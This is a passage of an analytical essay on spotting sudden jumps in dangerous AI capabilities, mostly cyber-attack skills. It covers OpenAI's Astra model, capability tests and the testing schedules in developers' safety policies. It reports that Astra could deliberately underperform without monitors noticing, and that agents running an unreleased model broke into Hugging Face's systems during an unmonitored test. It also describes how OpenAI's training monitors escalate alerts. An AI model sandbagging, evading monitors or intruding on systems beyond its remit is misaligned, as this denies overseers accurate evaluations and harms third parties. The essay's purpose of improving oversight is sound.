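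A fall in the tokens or computation used per solved problem could also be a sign of an abstraction, because a solution with fewer decisions should usually be shorter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports such a fall for attacks on recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The company's Astra model built working attacks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. But a model would also use fewer tokens if its developers had trained it to be brief.

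The average can also make a more efficient model look less efficient. Suppose an old model solves 50 easy problems with 20,000 tokens each. A new model solves the same problems with 10,000 tokens each, but it also solves 50 hard problems with 60,000 each, which raises its average to 35,000. Testers should therefore compare the two models on the problems that both can solve. Even on those problems, a capability can improve without a drop in token use. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning nearly doubled a model's success rate while its solutions became twice as long.

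The most direct warning sign is that a model succeeds when testers give it a hint, a tool or the part they think it lacks. If the model in the five-stage example completes the attack once testers supply the fifth stage, that stage was the only obstacle. Testing with help replaces a score of zero with an estimate of how many parts are missing. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts show that performance with hints can predict performance without them, at least in mathematics.

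A hint can make a model look more capable than it is by giving away the answer. A model may also fail to use a good hint, as some solvers did with the abstractions in *RLAD*. And testers can supply only a part that somebody already has, so they can't provide the missing stage of a kind of attack that nobody has invented.

Internal precursors might appear earlier than any of these signs, but evaluators need to know the mechanism behind a capability to look for them, and they can be false alarms when something else blocks the capability.

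All of these measurements also assume that the model performs as well as it can. In adversarial tests for OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors detecting it. These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does this on its own. Still, a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability.

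### A cyber test that ran out

A dangerous capability can quickly outgrow its tests. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's internal hacking exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI warned that its next models might reach the level it calls High. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so the rising score provided about three months' warning.

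OpenAI had less warning that a model might reach the next level, Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra after expert assessments and a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

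OpenAI then had the opposite problem from a score of zero when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the ability goes, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so the test can't measure small improvements. But Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which a score wouldn't have captured. When experts had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, it broke into both.

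By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The release came 27 days after the first public warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model because of its cyber abilities.

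These tests detected the capability during development, but they don't show that it appeared suddenly. Distinguishing a jump from a fast climb would require a series of scores from successive copies of Astra, which OpenAI's public account doesn't include.

Developers who underestimate what a model can do may not put adequate safeguards in place. In a separate incident, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

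### How the rules allow for jumps

Developers can allow for jumps by testing often or by leaving a safety margin, which means acting while a model still seems some distance from danger. A developer with a wider margin can test less often. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, combined the two approaches. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning. It also planned early-warning tests with alarm thresholds low enough to catch a model before it could reach a dangerous level between tests.

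Anthropic's early policy also had a sixfold margin, but in the change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) records that one set of tests had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal in 2024 because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but a capability jump would break that assumption. Even the longest lead in Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 4.3 times the computation, was less than sixfold. The hints method has since achieved much longer leads, but on problems with known solutions.

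In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the number with a judgment, and the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept that approach. The company could release a model under its existing safeguards if it judged the model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding this hard to judge for AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

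Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. It had originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, relies more on published arguments about risk. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It reasons that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

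Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines apply to publication, so Anthropic may test more often. The 30-day period begins only once the company recognises the risk, so it does not begin if tests miss the capability.

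METR's time horizon currently doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows about threefold in six months and by a fifth in 30 days. Six months is therefore a long time between evaluations even without a jump. Evaluations scheduled months apart would not catch a jump like the one on HAS puzzles, where a whole training run took about three days.

One of Anthropic's thresholds also shows why a margin is useful. The company's policy treats AI research as highly automated if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8 times, is too wide to establish whether the company has crossed that threshold, although the baselines differ somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. For example, an alarm at 1.5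 times the earlier rate would give the company time to prepare before the evidence became clear.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development (AINews). Reaching High can therefore give early warning of Critical. In cybersecurity, it gave about six months' notice, from February to August 2026.

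OpenAI has since moved towards more safety checks during training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it would extend the framework to combine its safeguards for training and release. A model like Astra must also pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before anyone inside the company may use it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any large reinforcement learning run. This would put checks closer to when a jump might happen, since a model can change a great deal within one run.

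Developers that sell in the EU also have to consider its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the tests and safeguards. OpenAI describes how it meets European and Californian requirements in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. At least every six months, it reconsiders whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities or if a new connection to other software increases the risk. The second rule matters more for jumps because it responds to changes in the model rather than following a schedule.

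### What frequent testing and wide margins cost

Suppose a developer tests for ten dangerous capabilities, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. Testing every six months produces an average of one false alarm in five years, but a jump goes unnoticed for an average of three months. Weekly testing reduces that delay to half a week but raises the number of false alarms to about five a year. If each false alarm stopped training for two weeks, the developer would lose about ten weeks of training a year.

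Requiring a second, independent test before any pause would prevent most needless pauses. If that test also had a 1% false-alarm rate, only one in 100 false alarms from the first test would lead to a pause, or about one every 20 years. The tests have to be independent because a fault in a shared automatic check would trigger false alarms in both.

OpenAI monitors training in a similar way. Detectors that use little computation examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. The system checks for dangerous behaviour rather than new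 abilities, but the same setup would work well for capability tests.

Testing more often can also make each test less thorough. When Anthropic had to test every three months, it once finished three days late because its staff wanted to improve how they drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts or write out its reasoning. A hurried test without these is more likely to give a score of zero for an ability the model has. The obvious compromise is to run quick automated tests on many saved copies of a model and thorough tests only when a warning sign changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists when such policies call for testing, and the times include during training, before release and after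 release.

Wide margins have a different drawback, because a developer may restrict a model that would never have become dangerous. Astra's safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and OpenAI expects them to be more disruptive at first than it ultimately intends. Still, a delay of a few weeks is worth accepting if the alternative is releasing a model that can break into well-defended systems. The same delay would be harder to justify for less severe risks, or for a warning sign with a poor track record.

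The burden also depends on what competitors do. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed capability thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Developers can forecast it, so everyone could anticipate when a model would reach a threshold. But like overall loss, it could fail to reflect a jump in one dangerous skill, especially a skill learned through reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text.

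To find out what a model can do at its best, testers give it tools, hints and thousands of attempts, but these conditions also let it do the most damage. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability test. More thorough tests therefore need stronger isolation and monitoring from the start, even for models the developer expects to fail.
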